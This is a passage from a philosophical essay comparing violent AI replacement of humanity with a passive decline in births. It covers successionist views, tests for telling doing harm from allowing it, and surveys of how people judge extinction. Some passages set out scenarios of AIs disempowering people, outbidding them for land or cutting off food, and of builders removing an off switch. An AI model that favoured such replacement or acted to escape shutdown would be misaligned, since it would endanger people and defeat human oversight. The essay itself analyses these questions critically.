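Humanity's share would also be hard to guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom point out that under ordinary democratic principles, digital minds who formed a huge majority would be entitled to control taxes and property, so they could vote to take away the 0.01 per cent. And although wealth would remove the financial obstacles to having children, it would not make anyone want them, so the human population could still shrink.

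### Whether missing lives make extinction worse

All these totals assume that a world is worse if happy people never come to exist in it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan agrees and considers human extinction the worst practically possible outcome. Roberts, who thinks extinction is in itself neither better nor worse than survival, sets out McMahan's argument and replies to it.

McMahan begins with Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that makes everyone alive as well off as possible but leaves them all infertile. In Roberts's numerical version, living people have a well-being of 10 if they take the pill. If many of them do not, living people have a well-being of 8, but many later people exist with a well-being of 10. Since the people who take the pill gain, if taking it makes things worse, that must be because of the people who would have had good lives. McMahan concludes that merely possible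 people matter for their own sakes, and that existing would have benefited them.

Roberts accepts both points but denies that they make extinction bad, because someone can matter without all of their losses mattering. According to Roberts's "loss distinction thesis", a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. When a car hits a child, the child's loss counts. A child who would have been happy but is never conceived also misses out, but this loss does not count against the world in which the child never exists.

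McMahan replies with an argument from parity. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong, for the child's sake, to create a child who will be miserable, so a happy child's interests should count in favour of creating that child. Roberts thinks the parallel fails because the miserable child exists in the world where the suffering happens, while the happy child does not exist in the world where the loss happens.

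McMahan also argues from the case of settling a distant planet, where most of the settlers would have good lives and a minority would have terrible ones. If misery counted against creating people and happiness did not count in favour, it would be wrong to settle the planet, which is hard to believe. Roberts answers that settling is permissible because each possible settler has a very good chance of a life worth living, and a parent may take a gamble with similar odds on a child's behalf.

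But Roberts still ranks the settled planet, with its miserable minority, below the empty one. Any long human future will also contain some miserable people, so the same ranking seems to imply that a painless extinction would be better than survival. McMahan's position also has a problem, which he acknowledges. If there is only a weak reason to create happy people, there is only a weak reason to avoid extinction, but a strong reason would give people a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept.

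McMahan's reasoning could also apply to AIs. If a world is worse because happy people never exist in it, it is also worse because happy AIs never exist in it, and creating the AIs could make up for the missing people. On Roberts's view, the losses of those who never exist do not count against a world, so creating happy AIs would not compensate for killing anyone. Whether AIs replaced humanity by killing people would then make nearly all the difference between a terrible outcome and a harmless one.

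### What successionists say

Successionists often appeal to evolution or to humanity's place in the universe instead of adding up well-being. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, writes in a talk summary that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In *The future of AI*, he calls it the inevitable next big step in the universe's development.

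In *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton to explain his views on AI succession. Sutton argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He concluded that succession to AI or to enhanced humans is inevitable. He agreed that the future he predicts could be good or bad, but he welcomes it because the universe would be moving from things that copy themselves, such as animals and plants, to things that minds design and understand.

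Patel objected that kinship is not enough, because people would worry about handing power to a future generation of humans they expected to be Nazis. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone shares, but said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which would rule out a massacre. He seems less firm elsewhere. When a reporter asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

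The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that AIs are "literally our descendants". He counts as "genes" whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, which for at least ten thousand years has mostly been culture. AIs will inherit human culture, including laughter, friendship, law and democracy, so in his view evolution gives people no reason to favour their own generation over AIs. He compares hostility to AI with forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case the people in space one day outnumber those at home. Hanson does not defend killing, and he thinks AIs are a long way from being able to kill everyone, or wanting to.

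Even if Hanson is right about descent, we can conclude very little from it about the two routes. People generally want their children to outlive them and inherit the house, but they don't want their children to murder them to get it. What natural selection favours is also a poor guide to what is right.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on the "Worthy Successor" symposium in New York in September 2025. Its organiser, Dan Faggella, described humanity as a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and asked whether humanity should let AI carry the flame if AI could spread it much further. The Center for Genetics and Society reposted an account of another of his events, where he described the aim as an intelligence so wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life. A researcher at a major AI company told Vox it would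 be fine if no humans survived, because AIs learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

Faggella's torch and the researcher's cheerful remark describe an outcome without specifying which routes to it would be acceptable. *The standard case for delaying AI* is clearer. It treats a preference for the human species as a prejudice, but says it would still be "a moral disaster" for everyone now alive to die.

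### Critics who want humanity to survive

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that total utilitarianism endangers humanity because people who hold it, or lean towards it, have great influence at AI companies. It describes the share that Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would leave to humans as a terrarium, and predicts that utilitarians forced to choose between human survival and a nearly perfect AI future would almost certainly choose the AIs. It cites estimates by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive.

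The essay's philosophical argument is strong, since strict total utilitarianism does have these implications. The evidence about people is much weaker. Critch's figures are one person's estimates, and the essay relies heavily on who has lived with or married whom. It also concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. Someone who leans towards utilitarianism but gives other theories some weight has good reason to accept the compromise.

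As an alternative, AI Frontiers recommends Eigenism, the view that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. Under this view, a parent may put their child before a stranger, and humans may put humanity before AIs. Shulman and Bostrom raise a difficulty for principles like this. An AI that has worked beside someone for years may be more closely connected to them than a person on the other side of the world.

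Other critics think humanity is worth keeping for its own sake. The Vox article argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, makes the related point that to value something is partly to want it to last, and human singing, jokes, friendships and family celebrations will end when humans do. AIs might finish humanity's scientific work and write better songs, but someone who loves their grandmother's language doesn't want a more expressive one in its place.

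*The standard case for delaying AI* suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments and seeing whether they still sound reasonable. This is a good test of the claim that human well-being counts for more than equal AI well-being. It is a weaker objection to Scheffler, because people can want their own traditions to survive without thinking that other people matter less. They would be wrong only if they sacrificed others to keep those traditions alive. Shulman and Bostrom rightly warn that many groups have justified oppression by appealing to their special status.

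Valuing humanity in this way gives us a reason to regret both routes, but it does not by itself explain why the massacre is worse, because the songs and jokes end either way.

### Equal outcomes and forbidden acts

Which of two worlds is better is a separate question from what anyone may do to bring one about. Suppose a museum would benefit equally from a painting whether a collector donated it or a thief stole it for the museum. Someone can think the two resulting collections are equally good and still think the theft is wrong.

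A successionist might rank a world of happy AIs above a human one and still accept a constraint on harming people that forbids killing them to reach it. A contractualist could add that the victims have an objection that no amount of AI happiness can answer. Both could accept that the resulting world would be equally good whether or not people were killed to reach it.

Knutsson (2022) shows that someone can rank outcomes in a startling way and still act modestly. He starts from the view that human extinction, without any successors, would be less bad than continued existence. On that basis he defends acts such as arguing that governments should spend less on colonising space and more on preventing violence. He excludes killing everyone and forced sterilisation from the paper's scope.

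A person who cares only about results cannot treat the ban on killing as basic, but still has a powerful reason to prefer the slow route. If humanity kills itself off to make way for AIs that turn out to feel nothing, 500 trillion lives are lost for no gain, and nobody is left to correct the mistake. A decline lasting 960 years gives people centuries to find out whether the AIs are conscious and to start having larger families if they are not. This reason does not apply in the two original cases, where the AIs are certain to be happy. In any real decision their happiness would be uncertain, so a utilitarian could judge active replacement much worse than passive succession without giving any weight to the difference between acting and not acting.

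## Is letting humanity fade really a case of allowing?

Passive succession seems easier to justify than active replacement partly because nobody appears to do anything to humanity. Birth rates fall, and people and AIs merely let it happen. That description fits a decline whose causes have nothing to do with AI, but it fits less well if AI companions keep people from forming couples, or if machines take the land where families would have lived. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling doing from allowing, and these tests give different answers in cases like these.

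### How humanity could decline without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how humanity could lose its place even if no AI ever tried to seize power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them by voting and shopping. A less obvious reason is that these systems need people. Firms need workers, whose wages pay for what the firms sell. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that the soldiers might refuse an order.

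If AIs did all this work better and more cheaply, most people would stop earning wages, and governments would depend on taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that depend on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. Nobody would have to plan any of this. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose customers to one that didn't, and a country that relied on human generals would fall behind its neighbours. Attempts to fix one problem could make another worse. For example, if the state shared out the wealth that AIs produced, people would become more dependent on a state that had less need of them.

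In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer control much. In the more severe one, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they cannot afford necessities, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. They write about human influence rather than birth rates, but people who can no longer afford a home would probably have fewer children long before they ran out of food.

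*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single defining event. A massacre, by contrast, happens at a particular time and has identifiable perpetrators.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, when people who lose their jobs also organise, vote and resist. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would run smoothly, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and explain why it might fail. Jedlička also takes up the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to a door. Inventors open it, but people decide whether to walk through. This matters morally because, if people decide at each stage whether to go on, the decline depends on their choices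 and it makes sense to ask who did what.

A decline in which AIs replace humanity could take at least five forms:

- Births fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and governments do nothing about it.
- Companies sell AI companions, and fewer people look for a human partner.
- AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until most couples cannot afford children.
- AIs that supply people with food and medicine stop doing so.
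- Engineers launch an AI system that crowds people out, notice what is happening and decline to stop it.

### Starting a harm and standing by

Philippa Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by how a person is related to the chain of events that leads to the harm. Suppose a boulder crushes Charlie, who is trapped on a hillside. Someone might have *initiated* the chain by pushing the boulder, *sustained* it by giving the boulder another shove when it got stuck, *enabled* it by clearing away a log that would have stopped the boulder, or *forborne to prevent* it by walking past. Foot counts initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as allowing it.

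Clearing away the log takes effort, so on this test a person can allow harm by acting. A person can also do harm through inaction, as in Foot's example of an actor who spoils a performance, rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled, by failing to turn up.

Warren Quinn found a case that seems to be a counterexample to Foot's test. A man usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour freezes to death. The man has clearly let the neighbour die, yet no deadly chain of events seems to have been under way when he left. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* defends Foot by arguing that what matters is whether the chain is "appropriately independent" of the person's behaviour, as the cold is independent of the helpful man, and not when the chain began. But it admits that Foot never explained what this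 independence consists in.

The gap matters for falling birth rates, which began long before anyone could buy an AI companion. A company that sells AI companions may not have started the decline, but if its product speeds the decline up, then on Foot's test the company has done more than let it continue. The company could object that the decline was already under way, but someone who shoves a boulder that is already rolling still does something to whoever is below.

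### Actions and alternatives

Quinn's own test is whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or an inaction. Suppose a rescuer driving two injured men to hospital passes Charlie without stopping, and Charlie dies. Driving is an action, but it explains Charlie's death only because it explains why the rescuer did not help. The rescuer's most direct contribution is the failure to help, so the rescuer allows the death.

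Quinn made an exception for people who act through objects. In his example, a passenger is riding a train to rescue five people. She sees someone trapped on the track and could stop the train, but lets it run so that she will reach the five in time. Quinn thought she kills the trapped person, although she never moves, because she controls the train and wants it to keep going.

Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, gives the counterexample of a man who sees a log rolling towards his enemy. The man could block it with a stone, but he leaves it alone because he wants his enemy hurt. He has control over the log and intends the result, yet he only allows the harm.

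Contraception is also a problem for Quinn's view. Taking a pill is an action and sleeping in separate rooms is not, but it would be very strange to say that couples who use the pill bring about humanity's decline while couples who abstain merely allow it.

Jonathan Bennett distinguished doing harm from allowing it by counting the ways a person could have behaved. If you pour salt on a slug, you count as doing the harm, because most of the other things you could have done would have left it alive. If you leave the slug in the path of a car, you count as allowing the harm, because most of the things you could have done would have left it to die. Bennett concluded that this difference has no moral importance in itself.

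The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two counterexamples to Bennett's count. In the first, unless Henry moves, dust will settle on a tiny electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so by Bennett's count Henry does the harm if he keeps still, although most people would say that he lets Bill die. In the second, an assassin named Sassan shoots Victor while another assassin stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Victor will die almost whatever Sassan does, so by Bennett's count Sassan merely allows the death, even though he shot Victor.

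Sassan's case matters most for AI companies, because one of the first things a company would say is that a competitor would have done it anyway. That may well be true, but *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* attributes the problem with Bennett's count to the assumption that people do harm only if their behaviour makes the difference to whether the harm occurs. Without that assumption, a company can do harm even if its rival would otherwise have done the same harm a week later.

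A simpler test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed, but this does not reliably separate doing from allowing. In Shelly Kagan's story of two princes, the younger squanders his inheritance and starves after his elder brother, now king, refuses to feed him. If the king had never existed, the younger prince would have inherited the throne and eaten well, yet the king only lets him starve. Similarly, even if humanity would have survived in a world without AI, it does not follow that AI killed humanity off.

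### Removing a barrier

Tests for distinguishing doing from allowing that work in cases about boulders often fail when someone removes a protection. Jeff McMahan imagines a person jumping from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If an enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills the jumper. But if the firefighter moves the same net to catch two other people jumping from a nearby building, the firefighter seems only to let the first jumper die.

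For McMahan, removing a barrier counts as allowing only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needed more work from that person to stay in place or was not yet protecting the victim. The firefighter's removal of the net counts as allowing, because the net was the firefighter's own and had not yet caught anybody. The enemy's removal does not, because the enemy did not provide the barrier.

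McMahan's three questions lead to the wrong verdict in the case of a hanging. A man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and the hangman pulls the lever. If the hangman owns the trapdoor and has to leave it in use to keep the man alive, the questions seem to imply that he merely allows the death.

Woollard's test builds on Foot's. Under it, someone's behaviour counts as doing harm if every fact linking the behaviour to the harm is "substantial". Facts about what happened are substantial, such as that Bob pushed a boulder, that it rolled, and that it hit Victor. Facts about what was missing usually are not, so behaviour linked to a harm through such a fact usually doesn't count as doing harm. If Bob instead drove on when he could have parked his car in the boulder's path, he is connected to Victor's death only through the absence of a car.

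There are two exceptions. An absence is substantial if it goes against what everyone takes for granted, like a missing actor or a room with no oxygen. It is also substantial if the missing thing was a barrier that belonged to the victim. Suppose a car is rolling towards a cliff and somebody removes a rock that would have stopped it. On Woollard's account, they allow harm if the rock just happened to be there, but do harm if the person in the car owned the rock and had put it there for protection.

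Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, objects that the test relies on what people take for granted. Some bombs kill by sucking the oxygen out of the air. In a long war where such bombs were common, a lack of oxygen would surprise nobody, so the test would imply that someone who set one off merely allowed people to suffocate.

The same problem would arise with AI companions. Most people still expect many of those around them to find partners and have children, so a company whose product prevented this would produce a surprising absence. After two centuries of decline, childlessness would be ordinary, and the same company selling the same product could count as only allowing births to fall. The test becomes more lenient as the damage grows, so it needs repair, at least for slow harms.

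Some philosophers would put removing a barrier in a category of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think people should make greater sacrifices to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and greater ones to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. Timothy Hall treats many cases of barrier removal as denials of resources, and thinks judging them depends largely on who has a right to the resource.

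### The five kinds of decline compared

The table applies the tests to each kind of decline, on the assumption that humanity's end would be a harm, which contractualists would dispute. Each row names the agent whose conduct is being judged, because one agent can bring about a decline that others only allow.

| Kind of decline | Foot | Quinn | Bennett | McMahan | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
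| Births fall for unrelated reasons (governments) | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | No barrier removed | Allowing |
| AI companions lower births (the companies) | Doing | Doing | Doing, unless rivals would have sold them anyway | No barrier removed | Doing, as long as people expect each other to pair off |
| Land and energy go to AIs (the firms that buy them) | Doing | Doing | Doing, unless rivals would have bought them anyway | Doing, because the firms did not provide the land | Doing if people had a claim to the land, otherwise allowing |
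| Food and medicine stop (the AIs that supplied them) | Allowing | Doing if the AIs switch something off, allowing if they stop working | Usually the same as Quinn | Allowing if the AIs provided the supplies and had to keep working, otherwise doing | Allowing if the supplies were the AIs' own, doing if they were people's |
| A system keeps crowding people out (its builders, now) | Allowing | Doing if the builders want it to continue, otherwise allowing | Allowing | No barrier removed | Depends on whether the builders act through the system |

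These tests were made for boulders and nets, so some of the entries are open to argument. Only the top row is unanimous.

Doing something that lowers the birth rate is not the same as doing harm, so the row on AI companions is less damaging to the companies than it looks. If someone opens a chess club so enjoyable that its members give up dating, fewer children will be born in the town, but the club has wronged nobody. Likewise, users who are happy with an AI companion have no complaint unless the company designed it to exploit their loneliness. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could find and use people's psychological weaknesses far more efficiently than today's recommendation algorithms do, and they also point to the rise of AI romantic partners. Showing that these partners lower births would take separate evidence, since people who spend the evening with an AI might otherwise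 have watched television.

Whether AIs that take over land and energy would be doing harm or merely allowing it depends almost entirely on property. A family whose farm the state seized for a data centre has a claim to that farm, while a family that loses its rented house to a higher bidder has a weaker claim, because on Woollard's account needing a thing does not by itself give anyone a claim to it. Somebody could argue that every human being has a claim to some share of the Earth, however the market has divided it, in which case outbidding everyone would be doing harm. So anyone who says that AIs would merely allow people to fade while buying up the planet is relying on a theory of ownership, whether or not they realise it.

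Ending the supply of food and medicine would kill people early, so it barely counts as passive succession. If people had built the automated farms and the AIs had only taken over running them, AIs that shut the farms down would resemble the enemy who takes someone else's net. If the AIs had built the farms and worked them every day, they would be more like the firefighter. But the firefighter moved the net to save two lives, and AIs that let people starve to free up electricity would have a much weaker reason.

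There is also a risk of circular reasoning. Experiments by Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that people's moral view of a behaviour affects whether they call it doing or allowing. Someone who already thinks a slow decline is innocent may therefore call it allowing, then cite that label as the reason it is innocent.

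### Builders who decline to stop what they started

The engineers are hard to classify as either doing or allowing harm, because they launched the system years ago and are now declining to stop it. Philosophers call this "letting oneself do harm".

In Jason Hanna's example, a woman one morning poisons a teapot that a man drinks from every afternoon. She later has a chance to warn him. If she keeps quiet, she fails to stop her earlier act from becoming a killing, though she does not poison him again.

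Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, uses two variations to show why her silence fits neither category. Suppose the woman has time either to warn the man or to pull two strangers out of a pond. People should ordinarily save two rather than one, but most of us think she must warn the man, so keeping quiet is worse than ordinary letting die. Now suppose two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by driving over someone trapped in the road. Most of us think she must not do it. Keeping quiet is therefore less bad than killing, because otherwise she would be choosing between killing two people and killing one, and she ought to drive on.

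Ingmar Persson doubts that either judgment can be justified. He finds it mysterious that what someone does now should matter so much more than what they did this morning. He also thinks it is somewhat self-indulgent to care more about your own victims than about other people's.

Unruh answers that the woman has already wronged her victim by poisoning the tea, and that people have special obligations to prevent or make up for the harm their wrongs lead to. Hanna had rejected this answer because of the case of a man with a condition that will make him violent in his sleep. The man ought to buy an expensive drug to prevent the violence, even if donating the money would do more good, yet he has not yet wronged anyone. Unruh replies that we also have obligations to people we can foresee wronging. For example, someone who tends to drive home drunk should book a taxi before going out. She concludes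 that letting oneself do harm is a kind of allowing, but is harder to justify than ordinary allowing.

On this view, the engineers owe more to the people their system is crowding out than a government that had no part in it does. If they could either stop the system or use the same resources to help a larger number of people whose troubles had another cause, they should normally stop the system. Having meant no harm would not be much of an excuse. Unruh thinks that if one of the tea drinkers had mislabelled a jar, so that the woman mistook the poison for sugar, the woman should still hurry back once she found out. Engineers who were fairly sure that their system was driving births down could hardly insist on waiting for proof, either. Even if the woman were only 75 per cent sure that she had used poison, it would be at least permissible for her to go back to the teapot instead of saving five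 strangers.

The obligation has a limit. If the system also ran hospital ventilators and switching it off would kill the patients, the engineers would face the same choice as the woman whose road is blocked. They would have to look for another way unless the stakes were high enough to override the constraint against killing, as the end of humanity might be.

They might also be tempted to remove the off switch at the start, so that nobody would have to make this decision. Unruh discusses a similar puzzle, in which someone can disable a button that they might later want to press, and admits that the doctrine gives no clear answer. Still, she finds it plausible that if people should reverse their wrong decisions when they can, they should not make themselves unable to. If she is right, having removed the off switch would be a poor excuse for people who should have kept it.

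### Whether humanity can allow its own decline

People can only allow what they could have prevented. Humanity as a whole has no government and has never made a decision, so it is hard to say that it is letting itself die out.

Unruh suggests that a group can let itself do harm only if its behaviour can make a difference and the group lasts long enough to be responsible for its earlier actions. A government that pays for coal-fired power stations and refuses to act on climate change fifty years later meets both conditions, even if every minister has changed. A city council that bought faulty railway switches and will not replace them does too. A pressure group that had nothing to do with the purchase, but could have shamed the council into replacing the switches, merely allows any resulting accidents.

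Humanity as a whole meets neither condition well. Eight billion people could reverse the decline if enough of them had larger families, but no institution could make that decision for them. If the decline lasts 960 years, the people who see it end will live some thirty generations after those who saw it begin. Saying that humanity allowed it is like saying that a beach allowed a man to drown. Some of the people on the beach could swim, others had telephones, and a few were asleep, so we would want to consider each of them separately.

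However, dividing the work among many agents does not turn doing into allowing. Suppose 100 firms each buy 1 per cent of the world's farmland, and families need half of it. If any one firm had held back, families would have had only 1 per cent, which is no use to them. No single firm made the difference, but together they took all the land. Each is in Sassan's position, because the other 99 would have caused the harm anyway. Barry and Øverland think the duty not to contribute to a harm is weaker when the contribution makes no difference. But Barry has argued that people should still accept significant inconvenience to avoid contributing, and a firm that passes up a purchase suffers no more than that.

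Who is allowing the decline may also change over time. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people would gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state. A government in the early decades could raise taxes on AI firms, protect farmland or slow the whole process down. If people later had no such power, they would no longer be allowing the decline, and any AIs that could still have stopped it would be the ones allowing it. The heaviest responsibility would fall on the last governments that could change course and could see that they were about to lose that power.

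### Who does what a machine does

An AI system might buy land year after year without a human giving an order. Fiona Woollard has considered a smaller version of this problem, the driverless car. Lightning that strikes someone violates no constraint against doing harm, because it is not an agent. But if a driver is too frightened to swerve and the car skids into a pedestrian, the driver has done harm without moving or meaning to. We treat the car as an extension of the driver's body, but nobody has quite that relationship to a driverless car.

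Philosophers disagree about who or what should fill the driver's role. Brian Talbot and colleagues argue that autonomous machines are more like natural disasters than agents, because the machines lack the consciousness that beliefs and desires require. Christian List argues that engineers could design driverless cars that make moral judgments and are responsible for what they do, much as companies can be. Sven Nyholm wants people to keep the power to adjust a machine and switch it off, so that they remain responsible for it as its supervisors.

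Woollard thinks the question may have no correct answer yet, and that people may need to agree on conventions about who counts as doing what a machine does. She rules out a convention that places no constraints on machines. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, she imagines a driverless car taking a patient to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The car should stop, even though the patient will then die.

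The choice of convention could decide whether engineers whose system crowds people out do the harm or allow it. If they are like drivers and the system is like their car, they do whatever it does for as long as it runs, and claiming that they only declined to stop it is like a driver claiming that he only declined to brake. If the system is an agent in its own right, it does the harm and the engineers allow it. If it is more like the weather, nobody has done anything to anyone. This last convention would suit AI companies very well, so they should not make the choice.

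### Where the advantage survives

Under the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, passive succession keeps its full moral advantage only if births fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Governments and AIs that stand by are then allowing a decline they did not start, which is easier to justify than a massacre. A company selling AI companions also has a good defence, but the defence is that its customers chose the product freely, not that the company merely allowed the decline.

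Allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it, but AI-run firms that buy up land and energy can claim this advantage only if people had no prior claim to those resources. AIs that stop supplying food can claim it only if the food was theirs to withhold, and even then they would need a very good reason to let people starve. Engineers who decline to stop their own system lose most of the advantage, because their choice would be easier to justify than launching the system again today but harder to justify than failing to stop someone else's.

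A real decline would probably mix several of these causes. Birth rates were falling before AI could have affected them much, and AI companions, rents and dependence on machines might each push them lower. A company could then cause the same fall in births that a government allows and a later generation can do nothing about.

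## What studies of extinction judgments have measured

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested whether people judge active replacement worse than passive succession. Psychologists have asked people how bad human extinction would be, and pollsters have asked them how likely AI is to cause it. One experiment came close to testing the difference by asking some participants to consider a catastrophe that kills people and others to consider one that leaves people unable to have children.

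### Death compared with infertility

The experiment was based on a question by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war that leaves 1 per cent alive. He himself thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second would destroy humanity's future.

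Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a similar question to the public. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99 per cent to 80, which made it more plausible that humanity could recover. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and one that immediately kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent and everyone dying.

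Schubert and colleagues say that a person finds extinction "uniquely bad" if they think the step from 80 to 100 per cent of humanity dying is worse than the step from 0 to 80 per cent. Someone who regards extinction as horrific may still not find it uniquely bad in this sense, because they may think the deaths of more than six billion people already account for most of the horror.

The main samples were 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Each participant received one of five versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe made 80 or 100 per cent of people sterile instead of killing them. Another was about zebras. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected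 order.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23.47% (50 of 213) | 18.75% (27 of 144) |
| People become infertile | 46.63% (97 of 208) | 28.75% (44 of 153) |
| Zebras die | 44.34% | 34.59% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long term | 50.25% | 39.45% |
| People die, but survival would lead to a utopia | 76.74% | 66.88% |

In Britain, the share roughly doubled when the catastrophe caused infertility instead of death. The American increase was smaller and narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). By a rough calculation, the American results are compatible with an increase of anywhere from almost zero to about 20 percentage points, and the British results with an increase of about 14 to 32 points. So the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

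The increase remains when people who gave an unexpected ranking are included. Among everyone who received each version, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 19 to 38 per cent in Britain and from 16 to 26 per cent in the United States.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate death and suffering, and so think less about the future humanity would lose. When nobody dies, the lost future makes up more of what is bad about the catastrophe.

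### Why the result does not rank the two endings

These figures do not show that people think extinction through infertility is worse than extinction through killing, and a small calculation makes clear why.

Let *D* be the badness of a catastrophe's direct effects on people if it strikes everyone, and let *L* be the badness of losing humanity's future. A catastrophe that strikes 80 per cent of people has a badness of 0.8*D* if humanity recovers, and one that strikes everyone has a badness of *D* + *L*. Going from 80 to 100 per cent therefore adds 0.2*D* + *L*, which is more than the 0.8*D* added by going from nothing to 80 per cent whenever *L* is greater than 0.6*D*.

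Now imagine someone who scores the lost future at 30, everyone's death at 100 and everyone's infertility at 10.

| | Everyone dies | Everyone becomes infertile |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm (*D*) | 100 | 10 |
| Lost future (*L*) | 30 | 30 |
| Step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent | 80 | 8 |
| Step from 80 to 100 per cent | 50 | 32 |
| Uniquely bad? | No | Yes |
| Total badness of extinction | 130 | 40 |

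This person finds extinction uniquely bad only when infertility causes it, yet thinks extinction through killing is more than three times as bad overall. Other people might have different scores and the opposite overall ranking. No participant in the experiment compared the two endings, so we can't tell from the answers which one people think is worse.

The experiment also doesn't compare acting with failing to act. Nobody in the scenario causes the catastrophe or stands by when they could have stopped it, so the results are not evidence of omission bias in judgments about extinction.

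Neither version involves consent. The infertility affects people who may have wanted children, which makes it more like the natural infertility virus than like couples choosing small families. AIs also don't replace humanity in either version. In the utopia version, participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. AIs could preserve both, which some people might find comforting and others might find worse than an empty planet.

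Even so, the results somewhat support the view that killing explains much of the objection to active replacement. If the thought of mass death is vivid enough to distract people from the loss of humanity's whole future, it could also dominate their comparison of a massacre with a slow decline. But this is an inference from what people attend to, which is only part of how they make moral judgments.

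About half of the British participants and most of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad even when nobody died, which is harder to explain. They may have thought mass infertility was terrible in itself, expected scientists to find a cure, or cared little about humanity's distant future.

### How stable the answers are

The figures varied widely between groups. Among students at the University of Oxford, 37 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77 per cent in the utopia version. Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people who considered reducing the risk of extinction the most important cause, and 86 per cent of them found extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version.

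These specialists also said whether they would rather prevent a painless extinction or a catastrophe that killed half the world's population but from which humanity recovered. This question separates extinction from killing and is closer to the philosophical dispute, but it still compares extinction with survival rather than two ways of going extinct.

In both national samples, people who scored higher on a test of whether they resist tempting but wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people to that judgment, though the correlation could have other causes. The finding is about how bad people think extinction is, not how they judge the different ways it could happen.

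In a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that the public's views on extinction may be relatively unstable, because a short reminder about the long term changed many answers. Surveys about replacement by AI will probably have the same problem. People could easily answer differently depending on whether a story dwells on the last lonely humans or the flourishing AIs.

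### What people have in mind when they think of extinction

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) is the most substantial later study. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, collected between 2022 and 2024, between 66 and 70 per cent of people said that it would be bad if humanity went extinct within about a century. Between 6 and 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Schubert and colleagues had found a similar result in an earlier American sample, where 78 per cent chose "bad" when the only alternative was "not bad".

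Coleman and colleagues also asked participants what they had been imagining. About half had pictured a sudden process and half a gradual one, but most had assumed a catastrophe that involved great suffering and killed everyone alive. Most people who call extinction bad in such studies are therefore judging something much closer to active replacement than to passive succession.

Participants considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought extinction would be bad even without suffering. This suggests that many people would see the end of humanity through low birth rates as a loss, contrary to the equivalence views on which a painless and voluntary extinction is not bad at all. The finding does not show whether they would blame anyone for it.

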